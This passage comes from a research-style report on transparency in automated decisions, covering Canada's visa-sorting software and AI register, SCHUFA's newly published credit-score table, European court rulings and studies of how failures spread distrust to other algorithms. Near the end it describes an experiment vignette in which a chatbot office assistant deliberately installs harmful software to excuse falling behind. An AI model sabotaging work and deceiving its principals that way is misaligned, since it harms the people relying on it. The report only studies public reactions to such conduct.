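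Officers do not see the sorting rules or the software's analysis, but they can tell when an application arrives without an automatic approval. IRCC trains them not to treat this as a reason to refuse. Dutch benefits officials similarly knew that a model had selected a claim, but not why.

### What Canada publishes

In 2019, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets rules for federal departments, introduced the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It applies to software that makes or supports administrative decisions. Departments must give prominent notice, in plain language, that software will make all or part of a decision. Afterwards, they must give the people affected a meaningful explanation of how and why the department reached the decision.

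Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, departments must also publish an impact assessment and at least a summary of an expert review before they launch a system.

The assessment is a questionnaire. For visitor visas, it has 65 questions about risks and 41 about ways to reduce them, according to *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026), a University of Toronto study of the system. Only nine of the risk questions ask for a long written answer. The resulting score places a system on one of four levels and determines the safeguards it needs. The visitor visa system is on the second level, which is for systems with moderate and reversible effects.

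IRCC released this assessment on 21 January 2022, three days before it announced that the software would sort all visitor visa applications from abroad. The software was older than the directive, and by then it had been sorting applications from China and India for at least three years.

In its 2018 expert review, the National Research Council praised the method as "excellent, simple and clear". Nalbandian objects that the council is a government body, so the government was in effect assessing itself. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) also acknowledges that the review does not cover everything in the later directive. The assessment describes tests for bias and logs of officers' decisions to override the software, but repeatedly notes that such material is not public.

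IRCC is nevertheless unusually open by the standards of the Canadian government. It says it has published more impact assessments than any other federal department or agency. A table on its website, *Uses of technology across the department*, lists the tools that approve eligibility and those that only assign applications to officers. Information was harder to get when Nalbandian did her research. She contacted 198 people through LinkedIn, mostly to ask staff at IRCC and the refugee board for interviews, and 89 per cent did not agree to take part, many because they feared sharing confidential information.

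IRCC still does not disclose the sorting rules. It says in *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* that withholding them helps to prevent fraud and protects the immigration system and Canadians' safety. The Dutch government gave a similar reason for withholding SyRI's risk model. The argument has some force, because if applicants knew exactly which answers led to automatic approval, some would give those answers even if they were false.

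### What applicants asked one another

Das and colleagues compared the official documents with 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about immigration to Canada, written between June 2021 and September 2025. They used a language model to represent the meaning of each post as numbers, and a second program to group similar posts into 42 clusters. Three clusters, with about 5 per cent of the posts, dealt specifically with visitor visas. The researchers read these roughly 160 posts closely, labelled the recurring concerns and combined the labels into broader themes.

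In the first cluster, people tried to work out why visas had been refused. One person wrote about a friend who needed a transit visa for a layover of about four hours on the way to Japan. The friend had declared C$1,500 for the stay, but the refusal letter said his assets were insufficient for the purpose of the trip. The study took its title from the writer's question, "Is this not enough?" In such threads, other users recommended proof of property or a letter from an employer, and warned against mentioning any wish to immigrate.

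The second cluster was about waiting. Users watched the official estimate for one kind of application rise from about 210 days to more than 390 and compared it with their own waits, which had reached 270 days for one user. A pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth in November, but IRCC had already refused the family visas, and she feared that another refusal would hurt their chances later.

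In the third cluster, people planned their applications. An Afghan living in Kuwait asked whether the whole family should apply together and how much money to show in the bank. Others wondered whether having an American visa would speed up the process.

Das and colleagues describe three gaps between the official account and these experiences. First, the department can explain its model to auditors, while applicants have to guess what counts. Second, the official documents hardly discuss how nationality and place of application affect people. Third, the assessment rates the system's effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", but delay matters to applicants because a visa that arrives after a birth or a wedding has lost much of its value.

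The posts show what puzzled these applicants, but Das and colleagues say they are not representative of public opinion. Someone who got a visa quickly has little reason to ask strangers for advice, so the people who gained most from the software are probably missing. The researchers also could not retrieve deleted posts. They read about 160 posts closely, whereas IRCC's automation has assessed more than 7 million applications across all its programmes, according to IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*.

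The study also provides little evidence about distrust of the algorithm in particular. Applicants rarely mentioned the software, and many wanted to know how to improve an application rather than to dispute the government's right to refuse it. Their suspicions could be about visa officers, immigration policy or the software. To tell these apart, researchers would need to survey a random sample of applicants, including people who got their visas without difficulty.

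### Questions the documents leave open

The official documents answer some of what applicants wanted to know, but mostly in general terms.

| What applicants wanted to know | What the official documents say |
|---|---|
| How much money is enough? | The sorting rules are internal, and the assessment gives little detail about what the software considers |
| Does my nationality matter? | China and India have their own models; the assessment mentions bias tests for gender but says little about nationality |
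| Does my travel history matter? | Some people who had approval to visit Canada in the past ten years count as simple cases |
| How long will I wait? | There is a general estimate, and complex applications take longer |
| Did the software treat my application as routine? | They describe the system but not what it did with a particular application |

Publishing the decision tree would not have answered all of these questions. It could have shown the friend with the layover why the software did not approve him automatically, but an officer refused him, possibly for different reasons. He needed to know why C$1,500 was too little for a few hours in an airport. In the experiments on refusal letters, perceived fairness also improved most when the letter included reasons about the person's own case.

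Secrecy may also cause some of the problems it is meant to prevent. Das and colleagues suggest that applicants who copy one another's guesses may present their circumstances misleadingly, which gives officers more to verify and delays other applicants. There are no figures for these harms or for the fraud that secrecy prevents, so it is hard to say which effect is larger.

New Canadian Media put the study's findings to IRCC in *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. IRCC replied that officers assess every application fairly regardless of country of origin, and that refused applicants receive written reasons and can ask it to reconsider. It cited its impact assessments, AI strategy and entries in a public register as evidence of openness. It also said its tools do not make or alter decisions. The tools do not issue final refusals, but IRCC's website lists the visitor visa model under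 "automated decision making" because the model approves eligibility.

Immigration lawyers interviewed for the same article were not satisfied. Yameena Ansari said that applicants have no formal way to challenge how the software classified them, and that the records they can obtain don't simply note whether it played a part. Yet in its strategy, IRCC promises people clear information and processes for challenging the outcomes of AI systems. Another practitioner, Cassandra Fultz, said she routinely sees refusals stating only that the purpose of a trip "is not consistent with a temporary stay", with no discussion of the evidence. In her view, such a refusal fails the Supreme Court's standard for a reasonable decision, whether a person or a program supplied the wording.

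A third lawyer, Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, argued that officers look harder for reasons to refuse someone once a system has flagged the application as high-risk. She pointed to internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each visitor application. Her argument is plausible, but she had seen risk indicators mentioned in officers' notes only a handful of times in thousands of cases, so either such flags are rare or officers usually leave them out of their notes.

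Applicants' questions about nationality have some basis in the department's record. In 2022 a parliamentary committee concluded that racial bias had contributed to low approval rates for French-speaking African students. That finding concerned study permits, so it does not show that the visitor visa software is biased. New Canadian Media reports that no comparable independent review has examined whether the newer sorting system produces uneven results.

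### A register of 409 systems

In November 2025 the Canadian government released its first public register of federal AI systems. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 systems listed, from 42 departments and agencies. About 86 per cent are for government employees to use. At the time of the analysis, 39 per cent of the systems were in operation and 44 per cent were still in development.

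Each entry in the register has fields for the system's purpose, users, developer, data sources and results, but about a quarter of the entries do not specify the data. Many omit how uncertain the results are, and few explain how staff learn to interpret the results or when they should overrule them. The border agency's Fuzzy Search, which helps to flag high-risk travellers and goods, draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Yet its entry includes almost nothing about how officers review the flags.

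Das and colleagues also found few completed impact assessments. They cite a separate count in which only 4 per cent of 303 automated government tools had a public assessment. The other 96 per cent did not necessarily break the rules, since the directive covers only tools that make or support administrative decisions. IRCC, for example, says that its tool for assigning study permit applications to officers does not need an assessment.

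Das and colleagues argue that this kind of selective disclosure creates an appearance of accountability. A typical entry describes a useful tool and the time it saves, and a reader may assume that trained officials are checking its results. But someone harmed by the tool cannot learn from the entry where an official used judgment, what could have gone wrong or how to object. They call this "visibility without contestability" and warn that it could erode trust over time.

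The first part of the argument is well supported, because anyone can check what the entries leave out. The warning about trust is a prediction, since the researchers studied the register's wording and not the public's reaction. Some of the gaps may also reflect the register's purpose. The government said the register would reduce duplication and help departments work more efficiently, and a government employee looking for a translation tool needs less detail than a traveller an officer has just taken aside.

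The researchers' most telling example is Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that condenses visa applications so that officers can read them faster. Lawyers have blamed it for generic refusals, but it does not appear in the AI register under that name. IRCC says Chinook uses no AI and makes no decisions, which would explain its absence. However, IRCC's own table of tools includes a spreadsheet aid that fits the description, with an impact assessment in progress.

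The definition matters because a simple program can affect people as much as a sophisticated one. A register limited to machine learning could have left out Robodebt's software.

### How Canada compares

Despite these gaps, Canada discloses more than most countries. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke et al., 2026) assessed 135 countries and jurisdictions and found that only 18 per cent, about 24, require governments to disclose their algorithmic systems. This was the lowest share for any policy the index covers. But 58 per cent had some framework on AI transparency in general, which means that many governments ask for openness about AI without being required to disclose their own systems.

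The index names Canada, Colombia and the Netherlands as notable exceptions. It praises the Canadian register that Das and colleagues criticise, but the two assessments are compatible. Adams and colleagues mainly recorded whether countries have disclosure rules and take steps to carry them out, while Das and colleagues read what the entries say. (The Canadian government provided some of the index's funding. The index's data end in September 2025, before the register appeared, although the text mentions it.)

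A study like the one of visa applicants would be difficult in most of the other countries, because researchers would have no official account to compare with people's experiences. Canada's documents made its shortcomings easier to find, so ranking governments by the number of published criticisms of their algorithms would penalise the more open ones.

### Telling the public and telling the applicant

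The Canadian case shows how disclosure to the public differs from notice to the person judged. Canada's public documents, like the Dutch register and the new Australian privacy policies, help outsiders examine a system, but applicants cannot learn from even a complete description what the system did in their own case.

The directive requires notice to applicants as well as public documents. One of the department's assessments (IRCC, 2023) lists plain-language notices online, in person and by mail. But a notice given to everyone before a decision can disclose only that the department uses software, not its use in a particular case.

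A personal notice would be more informative for some applicants than for others. The software can only approve, so people whom IRCC has refused as ineligible can already work out from the public documents that an officer judged their eligibility. A notice that the software had not approved them would add little, and a specific reason for the refusal would help them more. People still waiting would learn that their application was not in the routine group. This might worry them needlessly, because IRCC says officers approve most of the applications passed on by a similar tool for visitors already in Canada.

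Personal notice would help most when the software relied on a mistake. Suppose IRCC's records wrongly show that a woman overstayed an earlier visa, and the software therefore sends her application to the slower queue. She would not find the error in the impact assessment, the expert review or the register, because none of them describes her file. If the department told her that the overstay record had caused the delay, she could send a copy of the exit stamp in her passport.

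## SCHUFA: a secret credit score opened to the public

Germany's leading credit bureau, SCHUFA, has disclosed more than Canada, which publishes documents about its visa software but keeps the sorting rules internal. SCHUFA treated its scoring method as a trade secret for years, but in March 2026 it introduced a score with a public table of points, so people can add up their own scores. The complaints since then help distinguish objections to secrecy from objections to the scoring itself.

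SCHUFA is a private company founded in 1927 so that firms could share information about how reliably their customers paid. According to *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026), it now holds data on about 68 million people, which some 11,000 companies can consult. When someone applies for a loan or a phone contract, or orders goods to pay for later, the business may ask SCHUFA how likely that person is to pay. SCHUFA bases its prediction on how people with similar records have behaved. The business then makes its own decision, and banks often consider income and spending as well. A low score can lead to a refusal, a more expensive loan or a demand for payment in advance.

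### One score for the customer, another for the bank

The old method drew on about 250 pieces of data, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. SCHUFA used them to calculate six industry scores, for banks, savings banks, cooperative banks, telecommunications, shops and mail order. From 2008 it gave consumers the *Basisscore* as a general guide. This number did not match the scores that companies used, so a person could have a good *Basisscore* and still be refused a loan because of a bank score they had never seen.

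People had to wait about three weeks for a free copy of even their general score by post, or pay €29.95 for an official version, according to Logan's *SCHUFA score will be simplified and available online from 2026*.

Critics had attacked the secrecy for years. In 2022 SCHUFA released an online simulator to show how it assessed people, but Basic Thinking's *Score-Simulator* (2022) complained that it explained the scoring only superficially. The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv, wanted the law to require disclosure. Its *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring* (2023) argued that people should be able to understand how a bureau had calculated their score and whether a company had used it in a decision. vzbv later added that bureaus should tell people whenever a company reports a missed payment, since such reports usually lower the score.

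Some consumers asked the financial regulator, BaFin, whether it was checking the calculations. BaFin replied in *Role of supervisors in the use of credit scores* (2019) that it did not supervise credit bureaus. The data protection authorities of the German states supervise them.

### Trade secrets and gaming

Companies usually defend secret scores with two arguments. The first is that if they published a method, competitors could copy it without paying to develop it, so nobody would have much reason to invest in a better one. The second is that people who knew the criteria could game the score, as the Dutch and Canadian governments argued about their own systems.

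The legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2026) write in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that both arguments justify much less secrecy than companies claim. Trade secrecy gives innovators time to recover their costs, but competitors are normally free to take a product apart or invent the same thing themselves. They can hardly take apart a scoring system that runs inside another company, so secrecy may last far longer than the innovator needs.

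Cofone and Strandburg accept that the trade secret argument is more plausible for commercial products than for systems a government builds for itself. SCHUFA therefore had a better claim to secrecy than the Dutch benefits office did. But SCHUFA's most valuable asset is probably its records of 68 million people, which a rival would still lack even if it copied the formula.

As for gaming, Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure creates a serious risk only if four conditions hold:

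1. The criteria are imperfect stand-ins for what the institution wants to know.
2. People can change the characteristics that the institution discloses.
3. Changing them costs people less than they gain.
4. The change raises their score without making them any more suitable.

The fourth condition matters because people can also respond to disclosure in useful ways. A borrower who learns that unpaid bills lower the score and then pays them becomes a better risk, and someone who finds a way around a mistaken criterion corrects an error.

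The paper's main argument concerns a conflict of interest that economists call a principal-agent problem, in which an agent is supposed to act for someone else but has its own interests and can hide what it does. Cofone and Strandburg treat public agencies, and companies in some settings, as agents of the public when they judge people. An agent may want secrecy to protect an honest method or to hide bias and careless design, and it will give the same two reasons either way. They conclude that institutions should not be left to decide for themselves what to disclose.

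Such a conflict can arise in lending. Suppose a bank lends €5,000 and expects to earn €400 in interest. If the borrower never repays, the bank loses up to €5,000, but if it wrongly refuses someone reliable, it forgoes only the €400. A bureau whose customers are lenders thus has a reason to accept many wrongful refusals to avoid one bad loan, and the harm to the people refused isn't recorded in anyone's accounts.

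Cofone and Strandburg would have regulators look first at a system's "error profile", which is how often it makes each kind of mistake and for which groups. A company can publish these rates without revealing its formula. If one group suffered many more errors, or if errors mostly went in one direction, the company would have to justify the pattern or disclose more. It could give the most sensitive details to an auditor and simpler ones to the public.

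This is a sensible way to test a claim of secrecy, but wrongful refusals are hard to count because a lender rarely finds out whether someone it turned down would have repaid. A large bureau could estimate the number from how those people paid their other bills, though people may treat a phone bill differently from a loan.

One can also dispute whether a private credit bureau is the public's agent. The German government took a more favourable view of the business in a May 2026 reply to members of parliament, printed in Deutscher Bundestag's *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (2026). It stressed that companies are generally free to choose whom they deal with, and argued that sound credit checks also benefit customers who pay reliably. These arguments support allowing credit scores, but not keeping the method secret from the people scored.

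### Who has to explain a refusal?

SCHUFA defended its secrecy in a case about a German woman known in the court papers as OQ. A lender had refused her a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked for an explanation, SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

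That answer left her with nobody to ask, as CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, sets out. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions that a computer makes alone, and its right to information about an algorithm's logic covers only those decisions. If only the lender made a decision, SCHUFA owed her no such information. The lender could not provide it either, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. (The American Fair Credit Reporting Act, by contrast, gives duties to both the bureau and the company that uses its report.)

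OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The authority declined to act, and she sued. On 7 December 2023, the European court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. Credit bureaus could no longer avoid the duty to explain their scores by saying that the lender made the decision.

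Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling relied on the German court's factual finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The ruling may therefore not cover a score that a lender treats as one consideration among many. It also would not obviously have helped the parents in the Dutch childcare scandal, since the officials who decided their claims never saw the scores.

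A second case, from Austria, settled further questions about what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by the bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

In February 2025 the court ruled that a bureau must describe its actual procedure well enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU press release, 2025) explains that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Providing the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. A bureau that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the secret against the person's right to an explanation,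 and national law may not automatically put trade secrets first.

The court thus favoured a kind of reason that did well in Henning and Langenbach's refusal letters. It also had an outsider decide about secrecy, as Cofone and Strandburg recommend.

SCHUFA has described its later reform as voluntary. It says people want more control over their data, and that the old scores dated from 2016, before small loans and comparison websites became so common. Huertas reports that commentators thought the two rulings had made greater openness practically unavoidable.

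### Adding up a score

SCHUFA launched the new score on 17 March 2026. People can see it for free in an online account, and companies that have adopted it see the same number. The score runs from 100 to 999 points, and higher is better. The table lists the twelve criteria and an invented example.

The example is a 27-year-old woman who has always paid her bills. She opened her first current account, with an overdraft, five years ago. She changed address ten months ago and has since opened a second account, taken out a phone contract and bought a sofa on account. The phone company and the furniture shop checked her credit in different months. She has no credit card and has never taken out a loan.

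| Criterion | Points available | What earns the most | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments reported to SCHUFA | 100–264 | None | 264 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | 20 years or more | 23 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | 15 years or more | 24 |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | 20 years or more | 6 |
| Age of newest revolving credit line | 0–36 | Over two years, or no credit line | 36 |
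| Enquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards in the past year | 0–117 | None | 82 |
| Enquiries by other companies in the past year | 0–99 | None or one | 71 |
| Instalment loans taken out in the past year | 0–66 | None | 66 |
| Longest time left on an instalment loan | 0–61 | Up to three years, or no loan | 61 |
| Status of instalment loans | 0–19 | A loan fully repaid | 9 |
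| Mortgage, or guarantee for one | 0–55 | Having either | 0 |
| Identity check | 0–38 | A check on record | 38 |
| Total | 100–999 | | 680 |

According to Expatica, the top band starts at 776, so her 680 points leave her 96 short, and she can see why. Another seven months at her address won't help much, but if she opens no accounts for a year, she will regain 35 points. Because SCHUFA adds the points, she can work out the effect of any change by subtraction. This comes close to the explanation the European court described.

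The table also shows results that she might find hard to accept. Suppose a man has the same record as her, except that he has had his home and his bank account for 20 years and no company has asked about him in the past year. He scores 877. According to SCHUFA's figures, if he had left a bill unpaid despite several reminders and only just settled it, he would have 100 points for payments instead of 264. His total would be 713, still 33 points more than hers. This assumes that no debt collector had enquired about him, since such an enquiry would lower his score further. While the bill remained unpaid, he would get no score, and SCHUFA would tell companies about the debt.

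SCHUFA justifies these points by saying that people who have recently moved are more likely to get into payment difficulties, and that people who have recently applied for many accounts and cards are more likely to default. This may well be true of the groups, but one can infer little from it about why this particular woman moved.

### How easily could people game it?

Because the points are public, anyone can also check how easily the score can be gamed. An old credit card is worth up to 81 points, but taking out a new one to raise the score can lower it at first. A person without a card gets 24 points because, as SCHUFA explains, there is no card debt to worry about. If someone with an old bank account and no recent applications takes out a card, those 24 points drop to zero for the first six months and the application takes off another 35, leaving the person 59 points worse off. A year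 later the application no longer counts, but the card earns only 23 points, one fewer than having no card. The card starts to raise the score only after two years, which is too late for anyone who needs a loan soon.

An easier tactic is to make all applications for accounts and cards within 28 days, because SCHUFA then counts them as one. SCHUFA's *Can I improve my scores* recommends this. Comparing offers is not a sign of financial trouble, so Cofone and Strandburg would probably say the tactic corrects an error. SCHUFA has also reduced the total weight of enquiries from 40 per cent in the old bank score to about 20 per cent.

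Huertas reports that, according to SCHUFA, the new score still predicts well and tests by its customers confirm this. People have had little time to change their habits, so gaming the score could still become a problem. Even so, SCHUFA now publishes the weights it once withheld as trade secrets and still sells scores, which makes its earlier secrecy harder to justify.

### Complaints about a score people can read

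Consumer advice centres soon heard from people who were unhappy with the new score. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), published in June, describes cases from March to May. The federation chose detailed accounts of particularly striking problems, and warns that they cannot show how common such problems are among people who seek advice or in the population.

Some people who could see the criteria thought them unfair. One asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" Another regularly compared prices and lost points for switching to cheaper providers. A man with more than €300,000 in available money and no debts felt harmed by a score of 695. None of the twelve criteria measures income or savings, so his score may be exactly what the table prescribes. He objects to the standard itself, and Lee and colleagues warned that explanations could prompt such objections.

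A 22-year-old complained that SCHUFA treated the ordinary circumstances of young people as risks. According to Jäger, SCHUFA says it does not use age as a criterion. But nobody aged 22 has held a credit card for 15 years, and few have had the same address for 20 years unless they still live with their parents. SCHUFA replies that two-thirds of people aged 18 to 25 have a "good" or "excellent" score.

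Other people could not explain a sudden drop in their scores. One reported having a high rating under the old system that fell sharply the next day under the new one. This person could use the published table to recalculate the new score, but could not find out what had changed, because the old formula was still secret.

A third group wanted information or corrections and got little help. Publishing the points had given them better grounds to object but had not improved how their objections were handled. One man wrote to SCHUFA in early April and had no reply by early May, although the law generally requires one within a month. Another disputed how long he had lived at his address, which could affect his score by up to 94 points. SCHUFA asked for an official certificate that he would have to pay for, and did not tell him where its information came from.

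According to Huertas, SCHUFA expected 83 per cent of people to stay in the same score class after the change, 9 per cent to rise and 8 per cent to fall, mostly from "excellent" to "good". But 8 per cent of 68 million is more than five million people, so even a fairly smooth change could produce a great many complaints.

None of this shows how often the underlying data are wrong. The government told parliament in May 2026 that it had no information on the extent of wrong or unlawful entries at credit bureaus. People can spot such errors more easily with a free account, although publishing the formula cannot prevent them.

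### The old scores are still in use

A person who knows their new score may still be judged by an old one. In March 2026, only about a quarter of the companies that had used the old industry scores had switched to the new score. SCHUFA expected that share to reach about half by the end of the year. Banks generally have to notify their supervisor and get its approval before switching, so the old scores will remain available until the end of 2028.

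Large customers have been slower to switch. Only eight of the 100 largest had done so, and SCHUFA expected 25 by the end of 2026. If large companies make most of the enquiries, probably well under a quarter of credit checks use the new score.

The woman in the example could therefore apply for a loan knowing she has 680 points and be refused because of a bank score calculated by the old method. The same mismatch made the *Basisscore* so unhelpful. Christine Steffen of the consumer advice centre in North Rhine-Westphalia, whom Jäger interviewed, criticises the transition because people cannot tell which score a company is using or how it was calculated. During these years, it would help if companies told people which score led to each refusal.

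### New rules on scoring

Since November 2026 Germany has had a new scoring rule, section 37a of its data protection act. Parliament passed it on 17 April, partly in response to the OQ case, and removed the old section 31, which covered the use of a score but not its calculation. The German court in the OQ case had seriously doubted that section 31 was enough under European law. The government says the new section regulates the kinds of data that bureaus may use and what they must tell people. People still enforce their individual rights through the GDPR.

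Restrictions on data could affect the points table. The old section allowed bureaus to use address data if they told the person first and did not rely on such data alone. In February, Bitkom (2026), an association of digital companies, objected that a draft of the new section banned address data without exception. Read strictly, such a ban could cover how long someone has lived at an address, though a narrower reading would only stop bureaus from judging people by their street or neighbourhood.

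The EU's AI Act adds duties because it classes most AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Companies that use such a system to help decide about someone must tell that person. People significantly disadvantaged by the decision can ask the company to explain its main elements and the system's role in it. These duties would apply directly to the lender, whereas the OQ case was about the bureau.

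However, the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, and they will apply to uses such as credit scoring from 2 December 2027 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", National Law Review, July 2026). It is also debatable whether a sum of twelve numbers counts as AI. If it does not, people scored this way will have to rely on the GDPR and the German rule.

The government is also paying for a study of what a fair and open credit scoring system would require. The study runs until the end of 2026 and includes a comparison with European countries that have publicly run scoring systems.

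### Who has measured trust in SCHUFA?

The most direct evidence on trust predates the reform and comes from a company with a likely interest in the subject. *Deutsche stellen SCHUFA die Vertrauensfrage* (Drescher, Bösel and Ruzicka, January 2021) reported how far 1,501 people trusted SCHUFA on a scale from 1 to 10. About 61 per cent chose a number from 1 to 5. Drescher founded the publisher, selbstauskunft.de, which is named after the reports people request on their own data. The survey lists no other sponsor.

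The sample included too many men, who were more distrustful than women, but weighting the sexes equally would lower the result only slightly, to about 60 per cent. A person who chose 5 may also have been lukewarm rather than hostile.

Drescher and colleagues' own figures suggest that wrong and outdated entries are not the main reason for the distrust, though the researchers say they are. About 21 per cent of respondents said such entries had caused them problems, while 61 per cent distrusted SCHUFA, so at least 65 per cent of the distrustful respondents reported no such problem. Secrecy may explain some of their distrust, but so may a refused loan or a dislike of being scored at all, and the survey does not separate these reasons.

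Nobody appears to have published a comparable survey since the new score began. The results of simply repeating the question would be hard to interpret, because people tend to approve of a procedure that favours them. They might trust SCHUFA more if their score class rose, or less if it fell, whether or not they valued the openness or had looked at the table. Responses from the 83 per cent who stayed in the same class would better show the effect of openness alone, especially if researchers knew which of them had looked up their points.

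## Whether one failure costs other AI systems public acceptance

Distrust of SCHUFA is mainly a problem for SCHUFA. It becomes a problem for hospitals and tax offices only if people start to suspect their software too. For one hidden score to cost other systems public acceptance, four things have to happen in turn:

1. Someone outside the institution exposes an assessment that it had not disclosed.
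2. People trust that institution less.
3. They generalise, expecting the same of other automated systems or other institutions.
4. They resist letting software make more decisions, and institutions hold back.

A scandal at one agency may turn few people against other agencies' AI systems, even if each step towards that opposition is fairly likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 per cent of adults hear about the scandal, half of them lose trust in the agency, a third of those come to suspect other agencies' software, and half of those oppose a new system they would otherwise have accepted. That is 5 per cent of adults, which would hardly show up in a poll, although a well-organised 5 per cent can stop a government programme.

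If one institution's exposure also damages trust in others, institutions have too little reason to be open. The earlier break-even calculation, which gave an illustrative threshold of 40 per cent, included only the trust that the exposed institution loses. If the other institutions together lose the same amount, the break-even chance of exposure for the whole group falls to 20 per cent. An agency whose chance of exposure is between 20 and 40 per cent still gains from secrecy, but by less than the others lose.

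The experiment on the CDC's health messages gives some evidence that exposure lowers trust in the institution responsible, although Dutch trust in parliament did not closely follow the childcare scandal. Psychologists and marketing researchers have done more work on whether people generalise from one AI system's failure to other AI systems.

### From Arkansas to Kentucky

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies, with 3,724 participants, comparing reactions to failures by algorithms with reactions to the same failures by people.

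In one study, 205 Americans read a news story about home-care cuts in Arkansas. A woman with cerebral palsy had received 56 hours of help a week until the state recalculated her needs and cut the help to 32 hours. Half the participants read that an algorithm had done the calculation, and the other half read that a person had. The first group then rated how likely an algorithm used by the state of Kentucky was to miscalculate disability benefits, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The second group did the same for a Kentucky state employee. The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

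Longoni and colleagues call this stronger tendency to generalise from machines "algorithmic transference". The table shows ratings from this study and four others.

| What participants read about | Another algorithm | Another person |
|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits in Arkansas | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| False fraud accusations in Michigan (participants with a background in technology) | 5.30 | 4.78 |
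| Unemployment benefits in Michigan, with the usual error rate | 5.44 | 4.77 |
| The same, in a study that varied what people read about other states | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| The same, plus a note that each state's system is very different | 4.64 | 4.45 |
| Disability benefits in Michigan | 5.39 | 4.60 |
| The same, but a person makes the final decision in the other state | 4.30 | – |

The proposed explanation is that people see algorithms as all alike. Participants in the third row rated how similar the algorithms doing such work across the country were to one another, or how similar the people doing it were. Algorithms scored 5.60 and people 4.46, and this difference statistically accounted for about 70 per cent of the gap in expected errors. Ignorance of the technology did not seem to be the cause, because participants who did well in a 16-question quiz on AI and algorithms generalised as much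 as those who did badly. People who were uncomfortable with new technology generalised more.

Two pieces of information removed the gap: that different contractors had built the states' algorithms, which therefore had very little in common, and that a person would make the final decision. An agency can honestly use the first only if its software is different, and two agencies that buy from the same vendor may well share a fault. It is easier to promise that a person will decide, but after the Dutch childcare scandal that promise should reassure people less than it apparently does.

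People whom software has already misjudged can also have good reason to expect another system to repeat the mistake. *Humble Machines* (2022) points out that institutions sometimes feed the output of one system into another. A low credit score, for example, can block a security clearance. The second system has no information about the illness or other misfortune behind the missed payments, so if one program wrongly marks a person as untrustworthy, the next is more likely to do the same.

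### How much did the failure itself change?

Longoni and colleagues' studies show that people who have read about a failure expect more errors from a second algorithm than from a second person. But because every participant read about a failure, the studies do not directly show how much it raised that expectation. Some participants might have rated Kentucky's algorithm just as badly without hearing about Arkansas.

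The note about different systems lowered the second algorithm's rating from 5.28 to 4.64, presumably because it gave people a reason to disregard Michigan's failure. If so, generalising from that failure added roughly 0.6 points. The true figure could be smaller, because the note might also have made the second algorithm sound better in other ways.

Three of the studies also asked whether participants would apply for help if they needed it. They were less willing when an algorithm had failed and another algorithm would handle their application. On a scale from 1 (likely to apply) to 7 (unlikely), parents and expectant parents averaged 3.97 for family benefits handled by an algorithm and 2.93 for those handled by a person. The expectation of further errors explained only 24 to 30 per cent of the gap in each study. In another study, of police software meant to prevent child abuse, this expectation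 explained about a quarter of a much larger gap in trust. Much of the reluctance may instead come from disliking having software handle such matters.

In the first experiment of *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), 720 participants read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a person. The assistant either followed normal procedure or deliberately installed harmful software to have an excuse for falling behind with its work. After reading about the misconduct, participants thought worse of chatbots or human assistants in general, depending on which they had read about. The two effects did not differ significantly.

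A second experiment, with 684 participants, gave the assistant a name and asked about much broader groups. One AI's misconduct still damaged opinions of AIs in general, but one person's misconduct did not damage opinions of humans in general. This is better evidence that a single case can harm the reputation of other AI systems. But people may draw wider conclusions from a chatbot that schemes than from a benefits program that miscalculates.

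People also generalise from failures they experience directly. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which participants used several algorithms for different prediction tasks. When one algorithm performed badly, participants became less willing to use the others, even though the algorithms were unrelated.

None of this research tests the effect of secrecy on its own. In both versions of the Arkansas story, the state gave the woman no explanation and no chance to comment, so this cannot explain why people judged algorithms more harshly. Researchers could separate secrecy from error with four versions of one story, in which a benefits algorithm is either accurate or wrong and the agency has either announced it or hidden it. They could then ask every participant about a hospital's software. If hiding an accurate algorithm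 lowered trust in the hospital's software, secrecy alone would be enough to damage trust in other systems.

### When people blame someone else

A failure can also reduce trust in the people involved while leaving trust in AI largely intact. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), participants judged a human expert who worked with AI. When the expert made an error, trust in the expert fell on all three measures, while trust in the AI did not change significantly. The experiment did not test whether these two changes differed significantly from each other, so the result is only suggestive.

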